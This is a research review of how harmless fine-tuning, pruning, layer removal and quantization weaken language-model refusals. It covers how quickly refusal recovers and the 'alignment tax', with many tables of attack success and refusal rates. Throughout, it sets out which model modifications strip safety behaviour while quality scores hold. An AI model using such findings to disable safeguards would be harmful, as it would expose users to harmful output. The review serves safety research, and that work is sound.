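Guo and colleagues also examined the model's activity as it began to reply to harmful prompts. They applied the model's final output step to the state after each layer, as if the computation had stopped there, to get a score for every possible next token. They then took the highest score among words that begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an answer. In the safe model, this margin became positive in the layers near the output. In the weakened model, it never became positive because the answer score rose earlier and further, although the refusal score persisted.

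To test which layers cause the difference, they copied the safe model's state at one layer into the weakened model, at the position where the reply begins, and measured how much of the margin returned:

share restored = (margin after copying − weakened margin) / (safe margin − weakened margin)

Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9%. A high figure is expected here, because only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so copying that state is almost the same as copying the output.

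The results for earlier layers are more useful. Copying an earlier layer's state restored less of the margin, which suggests that the weakened model's later layers turned a state that should have led to refusal into an answer. But later layers also read from other positions in the prompt, which still held the weakened model's states. Copying the states at every position would show how much of the failure comes from the later layers.

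### Damage without gradient conflict

Harmless fine-tuning could disturb a narrow link even if no training example directly opposes safety. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on even the least conflicting Alpaca examples left attack success rates above 52%, so gradient conflict can't be necessary for the damage.

The researchers had to choose those examples before fine-tuning began, and conflict could still develop later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, worked out how. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and K the curvature matrix of that loss. After training for a short time t, the parameters have moved by about

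−t g + ½ t² K g

If g has no component in the directions that matter for refusal, the first term does no harm. But Kg may still have a component in those directions, and the movement it causes grows with t². Damage grows with the square of the distance moved, so it grows with t⁴. Training for twice as long then does 16 times as much damage, compared with 4 times if g itself had pointed in a harmful direction.

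This law holds only early in training and only if the fine-tuning loss curves in the right way. Springer and colleagues measured how far the finished update lay along the directions to which safe responses were most sensitive, instead of measuring that curvature, which takes too much computation in language models. After full fine-tuning, the more damaging datasets generally scored higher on this measure, apart from one set of 100 Alpaca examples. There was no clear relationship between damage and score after LoRA training. Because the score uses only the finished update, it also can't show whether training started in a harmless direction and later turned away from it.

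Springer and colleagues associate safety with sharp directions, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes a model flatter. Both can be right, because a few of a model's directions may be much sharper than the rest even if all of them are flatter than before safety training.

### Quick recovery as a test of capacity

Guo and colleagues saw refusal recover quickly, with 10 safety examples after the 100-example run and 50 after the 5,000-example run. This suggests that training on harmless data had disrupted the model's access to refusal. If the harmless data had instead taken over capacity that refusal needs, restoring refusal should also have made something else worse.

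Recovery after the 5,000-example run did little harm to most other scores. In the models that had received 10,000 extra safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen. But it rose slightly in the models with 256 extra examples, so the drops aren't clear evidence of a shortage of capacity. None of these tests measured how much the models retained of what they had learned from Alpaca, which would be most likely to suffer if refusal could recover only by regaining lost capacity.

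Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, did measure the newly learned skill. They fine-tuned three chat models on harmless tasks, then trained each one ten times on a single refusal chosen from 256 candidates. The table gives the results for summarising conversations, the task that damaged safety most. The skill score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

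| Model | ASR at the start (%) | ASR after fine-tuning (%) | ASR after recovery (%) | Skill before recovery | Skill after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

On this task and two others (database queries and school mathematics), recovery never lowered the score on the new skill by more than 0.3 points. This is stronger evidence against a shortage of capacity than the speed of recovery, because these models evidently had room for both refusal and the new skill.

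The results in the table also give some support to the objection that quick recovery only shows that refusal is easy to learn. All three models ended up safer than they had been before fine-tuning, so the single example must have taught them to refuse more often, as well as restoring what they had lost. In a separate test on Llama 2, a refusal about any one of 11 kinds of harm reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%. One refusal apparently generalises to many kinds of harm, as it would if the model used a shared mechanism to refuse them.

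Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the small number of directions in the safety gradient. For each weight matrix, the 20 strongest directions contained 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. But they computed this gradient from a single short example. Each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so any example that short would give a gradient with few directions, whatever its subject. They also report that the gradient overlapped heavily with the average gradient over all 256 safety examples, which is better evidence that different refusals change the model in similar ways.

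Jain and colleagues compared relearning a behaviour with learning it for the first time, using models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned some models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They also trained a control model to write twists after pretraining it on stories without any. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control started with twists in 12% of stories. After 30 updates, the two fine-tuned models reached 44% and 56%, while the control reached 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and the advantage would be just two to four stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, since the control's loss never fell as low as that of the other models.

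That comparison concerns an ability from pretraining, whereas developers add refusal late. In experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong, which are closer to the case of refusal, models that had received more safety training earlier relearned it faster. If refusal were merely easy to learn, the earlier training should have made no difference.

Guo and colleagues found a similar hint when they started each reply with "I'm sorry". After 100 harmless examples, this reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Some reduction would be likely even in a model without safety training, because a refusal naturally follows an apology. The larger effect in the second model suggests that more of its safety training had survived.

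### Does safety have its own region?

A narrow link could still use the same parameters as everything else. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has directions of its own in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions of the weight change that had turned each pretrained model into a chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat models further and kept only the part of the new update along those directions. The directions strengthened the effects of both useful and harmful training. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful training.

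In one experiment, the fine-tuning data was 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers. The table shows how much of each effect remained when the researchers kept only the part of the update along the main quarter of directions. The percentages compare the resulting model's scores with those of the original and fully fine-tuned models.

| Model | Gain in mathematics retained (%) | Rise in harmfulness retained (%) |
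|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 39 |

There is no consistent pattern across model sizes. The directions carried more of the mathematics gain in the smallest model and more of the harmfulness in the largest. The 14% share of the mathematics gain in the largest model is imprecise, because that model's accuracy rose by only 7 points. In other tests, updates from useful and harmful training overlapped more with each other than the harmful updates did with the reversal of the original chat training. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the analysis with models trained only on safe responses and again found no separate safety region.

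These results are compatible with the finding that a few directions control refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues compared large groups of directions, which can overlap heavily even if a single direction within them separates refusing from answering. That direction is also in the model's activations, and the weights that produce it may serve many other purposes. *LSSF* (2026) describes a way to restore safety by extracting a small set of directions from a weight change and adding them to a fine-tuned model. Even if adding these directions produces refusals, the original refusals may have depended on much more than them.

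Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied how a model's parameters move during harmless fine-tuning. They defined a danger direction as the change that harmful training makes to the parameters, and a safety direction as the change that further safety training makes. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its parameters moved consistently along the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction. The movement was fast at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. They conclude that a model's parameters can drift only so far before its safety collapses.

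The lack of movement along the safety direction suggests that harmless fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse safety training, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea that it creates a new pathway. But the researchers obtained the danger direction through supervised fine-tuning, which they also used on Dolly, and the safety direction through direct preference optimization. The movement towards danger might therefore partly reflect what all supervised training on direct answers has in common. The overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found between useful and harmful updates would suggest this too. A safety direction from supervised training on refusals would be a fairer comparison.

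## What pruning and quantization remove first

Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, disturbs old behaviours while it teaches new ones. Pruning and quantization shrink a model without training it on new data, so overwriting can't explain what the model loses. Compression is therefore the most direct test of a capacity shortage, with capacity measured in parameters for pruning and in bits for quantization.

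Pruning and quantization are imperfect tests of capacity competition because deleting or rounding a weight also disturbs the computations that used it. A behaviour may therefore fail even though the smaller model still has room for it.

### Deleting weights and rounding them

The simplest form of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda, a widely used method, also considers the signals that each weight receives. It runs a sample of ordinary text through the model and scores every weight:

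importance = |weight| × typical size of its input

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of about 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda deletes it before a weight of 0.1 with inputs of about 10, which scores 1. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. Depth pruning removes whole layers.

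Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse scale. With a step of s and an offset of z, a weight w becomes

s × round((w − z) / s) + z

Four bits allow 16 values. If the step s is 0.1 and the offset z is 0, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each small group of weights usually has its own step and offset, and storing these for every 64 weights raises the average from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight. AWQ reduces the rounding error on weights that receive large inputs. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for earlier errors. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its quantized versions are named for their approximate number of bits per weight, from Q2_K to Q8_0.

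Pruning and quantization methods are designed to preserve either the weights or the model's behaviour on a small sample of text, often from Wikipedia or the web. Such text contains few harmful requests, so weights that matter mainly for refusal might look unimportant and be damaged more. If this effect were strong, compression guided by sample text should harm different abilities than random damage to the weights would.

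### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci compared random and guided damage in eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For random damage, they added noise to the weights, set weights to zero, switched off neurons or removed layers. For guided damage, they compressed the models with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested the models on 16 tasks, including sums, capital cities, school science and common sense. For each task, the models had to choose the answer from a list, write it, put it in a JSON template, or write it twice. Wang and Bagci registered their main predictions in advance.

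They found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

share retained ≈ e^(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. At a strength of 0.5, a task with a fragility of 1 keeps 61% of its score above guessing, and one with a fragility of 3 keeps 22%. Stronger damage lowers both percentages but never changes their order.

Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under any two kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90). The order under compression was almost as close to the order under random damage (median correlation 0.875), so using sample text to choose weights made little difference to which of these tasks failed first.

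Adding noise to the weights broke the tasks in much the same order as pruning, even though noise neither removes weights nor stores them in fewer bits. The order therefore seems to depend more on how much disturbance each ability can withstand than on competition between abilities for the remaining weights. But noise also limits how much information the weights can carry, so this result doesn't rule out a shortage of capacity.

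Three properties predicted the order in which tasks failed. One was the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. It explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks, and halving it made a task roughly four times as fragile. Answer frequency mattered within tasks that test recall, where facts with rare answers failed first, just as rare tasks are the hardest for a small model to learn. For capital cities, the frequency of the capital's name in a sample of pretraining text predicted survival, but that of the country's name did not.

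Answer format had the largest effect. Under compression, writing an answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it, using the JSON template was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing the answer twice was 6.5 times as fragile. Much of the extra loss was superficial. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format were broken templates, and most of those replies still contained the right answer.

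Under GPTQ, the order of loss matched the order under random damage within each model, but one model's order barely predicted another's (median correlation 0.095). The order also did not extend reliably to long answers. Wang and Bagci had predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of model and long task would keep their place in the order, but only 10 did.

### Where refusal falls in the order

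Refusal was not among Wang and Bagci's tasks, so any forecast about it is an inference. A refusal follows no strict template and can be worded in many ways, which should make it fairly robust. Its margin would be the gap between the probability of starting a refusal and that of starting an answer. As compression increases, a model should therefore stop refusing disguised requests before blatant ones. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites Razan and Shivam's finding that 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model, which fits this forecast.

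In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and five other abilities after removing an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four small models. Their safety score averages how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything scores 50%, which is the floor. The table shows how much of each score's margin above its floor the models retained, as a share of the original margin.

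| Ability | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| General knowledge | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Safety | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Safety was never one of the two worst-affected abilities, and in Qwen it held up best. Function calling and mathematics collapsed in every model. This fits Wang and Bagci's findings that strict templates are fragile and that sums become more fragile with each added number. The knowledge figures for Llama and OLMo are unreliable because both models scored close to chance before compression.

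The share of unsafe requests that the models refused still fell, from 66–97% to 29–51%. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the replies that were not refusals were harmful, and a model that can no longer do simple mathematics may not give usable instructions for anything dangerous.

The researchers then trained the pruned models on a million tokens spread evenly over six kinds of data, including refusals. The safety score returned to within about 4% of its original value, while mathematics recovered only 15% to 38% of its original score. This training added no layers, so the pruned models already had the capacity for refusal, and pruning had damaged the way they produced it.

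### Steady quality, falling refusal

The most alarming results come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers 51 combinations of model and number format. These include six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, at up to seven levels of precision in the GGUF family, plus 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The paper defines "hidden danger" as a fall in refusal of at least 10 percentage points while a quality score falls by no more than 2. Nine versions met this definition.

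| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
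| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together. In the 22 compressed versions from Q4_K_M to Q8_0, the refusal rate, as measured by an automated judge, never changed by more than 3 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of the labels it checked and changed none of the nine classifications.

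The evidence that quality held is weaker than the evidence that refusal fell. The quality score in the table, BERTScore, measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference text. Rounding the weights is unlikely to make a model better, so the score's rise of more than 8 points for Llama 3.2 1B probably reflects a change in style or length. A model could also keep producing similar text while losing accuracy in mathematics or recall.

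The near-identical rise under AWQ and GPTQ suggests a shared cause, possibly the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, the baseline appears to have been an 8-bit GGUF file. If the programs formatted the prompts differently, that alone could have changed how often the models refused.

Kadadekar also compared the direction for refusal in each model's internal activity before and after compression with AWQ or GPTQ. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every compressed version, including those that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. Compression had evidently not erased the direction, so something else must have kept it from producing refusals.

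### A shortage of bits or an unlucky error

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that quantization reduced harmful compliance in one and increased it in another. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get past refusal) at 16 bits and with 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 18.0% of replies at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an automated judge. Human labels gave a larger but less precise increase. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

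In Kadadekar's table, Llama 3.2 3B also lost more than 20 points of refusal. The two studies used different prompts, compression methods and software, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to say that 4-bit compression weakens refusal even in this one model. Both found that Q4_K_M changed little.

To find out why the shifts occurred, Kaya changed the original weights by the same overall amount but in different patterns. Shuffling the rounding errors or using random noise moved the results a few points in either direction, averaging close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the shift. Applying half of each error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although its predictions on harmless replies barely changed.

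Weights with reversed or halved errors do not fit on a 4-bit scale, so those models were not short of bits, yet refusal still shifted. This is strong evidence that the particular pattern of rounding errors caused the shifts, at least in these two models. Comparing formats leads to the same conclusion. Q4_K_M, which averages 5 bits per weight, did not shift refusal in Qwen2.5 3B, but another format with 5 bits per weight did.

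The number of bits also does not explain the results of Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They rounded both the weights and the internal signals to 4 bits, then tested the models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, and on 11 general tasks. Crude rounding destroyed both safety and general performance, but methods that first transform the numbers to make them easier to round preserved most of both. The next table uses the lowest score from crude rounding or basic GPTQ as an approximate floor.

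| Model | Method | Safety questions, share retained | General tasks, share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuaRot | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OSTQuant | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B | QuaRot | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | OSTQuant | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2 7B | QuaRot | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | OSTQuant | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The safety score fell further in all six comparisons, though only slightly in some. The safety questions test knowledge about safety rather than refusal. Wee and colleagues then chose the transformation to keep the compressed model close to the safety-trained model and far from the pretrained one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the safety score from 57.5 to 60.1 without lowering the average on the general tasks. Both versions used 4 bits, so a 4-bit model can hold more safety knowledge than OSTQuant preserved.

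### Stereotypes at low precision

Bias tests can also show how compression affects trained restraint. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) compressed three models to as few as 3 bits and asked them 12,148 of BBQ's ambiguous questions, five times each. The right answer to these questions is "unknown".

After quantization to 3 bits, between 6% and 21% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew at least one. This measure counts only questions that could get worse, so it makes the damage look one-sided. Questions that had always drawn stereotyped answers drew fewer after compression. Overall, stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. The models kept about 69% of their original margin over the 33% of "unknown" answers expected from guessing.

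Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality measures miss this damage. That is doubtful at 3 bits, where perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased by 10% to 83%. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5%, and models gave stereotyped answers to between 2.2% and 5.6% of the questions they had previously answered without bias.

Their companion study, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), includes a clearer case of bias appearing before other damage. The table shows the results of deleting 50% or 70% of the weights with Wanda.

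| Model | Stereotyped answers, original (%) | Stereotyped answers, half deleted (%) | Rise in perplexity, half deleted (%) | Stereotyped answers, 70% deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 46.5 | 33.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 51.9 | 3.5 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 14.9 | 14.4 | 27.6 | 38.1 |

After half its weights were removed, Mistral predicted text almost as well as before but gave stereotyped answers far more often than chance. Gemma and Phi became much worse at predicting text, but their bias scores held steady.

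Mistral had the weakest restraint from the start, choosing "unknown" 60.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Gemma and 79.8% for Phi. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Mistral's instruction-tuned model had no explicit safety training. Mistral's early failure would fit Wang and Bagci's finding that models lose what they have learned least securely, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

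### Deleting the parts that seem to matter for safety

If refusal depended on a small set of components, damaging them should reduce refusals more than damaging other components. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA 1.6 13B, which answers questions about images. They ranked its components by their influence on the choice between refusing and answering, then used the pruning method Wanda to delete half the weights in the top 30. The model refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with an average of 32.6% when they pruned 30 components chosen at random. Pruning the 51 components ranked as unimportant for safety reduced refusals further, to 27.7%, and made 12.6% of replies incoherent.

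Wanda keeps the weights that ordinary inputs use most, so a pruned component may keep much of its function. This makes the result weaker evidence than removing the components entirely. Still, it suggests that pruning a component identified in this way harms refusal no more than pruning any other.

When Elluru and colleagues pruned the whole model by half, coherent refusals fell from 39.0% to 22.0%, but harmful answers also fell, from 61.0% to 56.1%. The remaining 22.0% of replies were incoherent. Counting only refusals would have made much of this general breakdown look like a loss of safety. Quantizing the model to 4 bits did less damage, leaving 33.9% coherent refusals and 1.9% incoherent replies.

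Deleting weights can strengthen refusal when researchers choose the weights for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at unsafe output raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that similar pruning increased refusal in safety-trained models but reduced it in models without such training. Ordinary compression doesn't target unsafe output, so these results don't predict its effects.

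### How often safety fails first

Safety fails first in a minority of these cases, and the compression method matters a great deal. Refusal fell while the quality score held in 9 of Kadadekar's 45 compressed versions. Seven of these were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, and the other two were among the 34 in GGUF formats, both at about 2 or 3 bits. Removing layers broke function calling and mathematics before safety in all four of Dhoka and colleagues' models. Deleting half the weights with Wanda damaged restraint before text prediction in one of Rath and Maliakkal's three models.

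Wider audits don't show a consistent order either. Kaya cites a study by Kharinaev and colleagues of 66 quantized versions, in which no method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

The largest losses of refusal are also poor evidence of a capacity shortage. GPTQ and Q4_K_M use a similar number of bits, yet refusal fell by as much as 68 points under one and hardly changed under the other. Developers can't use the number of bits or a steady quality score to tell whether a compressed model still refuses, so they have to test each version directly.

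## Whether larger models have room for both safety and skill

If refusal competes with other abilities for capacity, a larger model should lose less ability when developers teach it to refuse, and it should keep refusing for longer during later training. The two predictions need separate tests, because a model could learn to refuse without losing other abilities and still stop refusing quickly under later training. Capacity here means the number of parameters, except in one theory of the loss of ability, which measures capacity in dimensions.

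### The alignment tax in early chat models

Safety training can reduce a model's other abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of it to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that modest interventions to make models helpful and harmless brought more benefit as models grew, and did not reduce the performance of large models.

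Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that whether this training reduced a model's other skills depended on the model's size. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over seven tests, including general knowledge, trivia and story completion. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the training made small models less accurate and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models more accurate. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well as they had before the training. Programming ability also fell in small models and rose in large ones.

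A shortage of capacity would produce this pattern, but so could two features of the training. It rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the large models may have gained by following instructions better. The human feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suited the large models better.

The reward models trained by Bai and colleagues provide better evidence. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict so strongly that a reward model trained on only one scored far below chance on the other. When models were trained on both and the weight on harmlessness was raised from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. These models trained on both goals from the start, so later overwriting can't explain the difference. Bai and colleagues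 suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let them apply each goal to the right requests. But 13 million parameters is tiny for a language model, and the larger one may simply have learned more from the same data.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that safety training greatly reduced the accuracy of such models at 32 billion parameters, well above the size at which the earlier tax had disappeared. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five passes through 1,000 safety examples. The first dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal. The second, SafeChain, contains long reasoning. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on competition mathematics (AIME),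 graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500).

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

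DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points but also removed fewer harmful answers.

The results for another 32-billion-parameter model, LIMO32B, don't fit this apparent trade between safety and skill. SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. If safety had taken capacity from reasoning, the loss should have come with some gain in safety.

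*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training:

tax = reasoning score before − reasoning score after

Some of the drop attributed to safety may instead come from the form of the answers. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly, and training it on a thousand brief answers to harmless questions might damage its reasoning just as much. A control model trained on such answers would separate the two effects.

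Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Huang, Hu and colleagues also tested, and got a very different result. Both teams changed all the parameters and made five passes through 1,000 safety examples. In the STAR-1 examples, the model reasons about written safety rules before it responds, and the training used a step size a fifth as large. DirectRefusal training lowered the model's GPQA score from 55.6 to 40.4, whereas STAR-1 training raised it from 56.6 to 61.6 and raised the average share of safe responses on four tests from 68.4% to 96.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model evidently has room for both safety and skill, so the data or the settings must account for most of the skill lost in DirectRefusal training.

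### Cost across model sizes

Wang, Tu and colleagues gave the same training to five models. The average over five reasoning tests changed by −1.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, −3.0 at 7 billion, −1.1 at 8 billion, −1.4 at 14 billion and +1.3 at 32 billion. Only the largest model's average improved, and the losses in the others did not shrink steadily with size. One of the tests has just 30 problems, so one answer on it changes the average by 0.7 points. The largest model also had the least to learn, as its safety score rose by 27.7 points, compared with 54.5 for the smallest.

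That last difference matters when comparing how much skill models lose, as results in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) show. The paper applied DirectRefusal to seven reasoning models using LoRA. The loss shrank with model size in the Qwen3 family but grew with size in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. The table orders all seven models by how much their harmful answers fell on StrongReject, a safety test.

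| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | Change in reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66.5 | 11.8 | −4.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.0 | 0.6 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.1 | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 63.6 | 33.6 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5 | 1.9 | +1.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 82.1 | 82.8 | −0.9 |

The loss in reasoning is more closely related to how much a model's refusals change than to its size. The 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter models at the top had similar falls in harmful answers and similar losses in reasoning, despite a 13-fold difference in size. The smallest R1-Distill model lost little reasoning ability because it hardly learned to refuse. Seven models from two families are too few to establish a rule, and their order differs somewhat on the other safety tests. But comparing sizes means little unless the models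 have gained a similar amount of safety.

The improvement in Qwen3 8B is also doubtful. Its GPQA score rose by 7 to 11 points under all six training methods that Lee, Park and colleagues tried, which suggests that the original score was low for a reason unrelated to science. On the other three reasoning tests, DirectRefusal lowered the model's average by 0.4 points. The trend within Qwen3 remains when GPQA is excluded, as the smallest model lost 5.7 points on the same three tests.

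The smallest model could become safer while losing less reasoning ability. Lee, Park and colleagues told each model that a prompt was harmful, collected its refusals, and fine-tuned it on them and on its own answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3 0.6B then lost only 1.0 point on reasoning. Its harmful answers on a second test, HarmBench, fell from 68.4% to 40.4%, compared with 43.9% after DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal did better on StrongReject, but it also made the model refuse 83.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.4% after training on its own data. Much of the reasoning loss in this small model therefore came from the training data. The improvement could have come from either the match with the model's own style or the harmless examples.

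### An angle between safety and ability

A theory by Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, separates the part of the tax that should shrink in larger models from the part that should not. It assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. Safety training shifts that activity by some amount, up to a fixed limit B. The change in safety, ΔS, is how far the shift goes along the safety direction, and the change in ability, ΔC, is how far it goes along the ability direction. If α is the angle between the two, the greatest safety gain possible for a given change in ability is

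ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose the angle between the safety and ability directions is 120 degrees and B is 1. A full step along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 units of ability. Turning that step by 30 degrees puts it at a right angle to the ability direction, so it leaves ability unchanged and still gains 0.87 units of safety.

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of abilities. With a single ability, this is cos² α.

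| Angle | Tax rate | Change in ability at the greatest safety gain | Safety gain with ability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 150° | 0.75 | −0.87 | 0.50 |

The name "tax rate" is misleading because squaring removes the sign. The rate is the same at 60 degrees as at 120, but at 60 degrees ability improves along with safety. Under the formula, safety and ability rise together at zero degrees, and the greatest safety gain reduces ability only when the angle is above 90 degrees. Young instead treats an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety requires a loss of ability.

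For the effect of size, Young divides the tax rate into two parts. Some abilities overlap with safety because of their content. Knowing how to make a dangerous compound, for example, draws on the same chemistry as recognising a request for one. Others overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart. If m unrelated abilities have random directions in d dimensions, then approximately

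tax rate = overlap due to content + m/d

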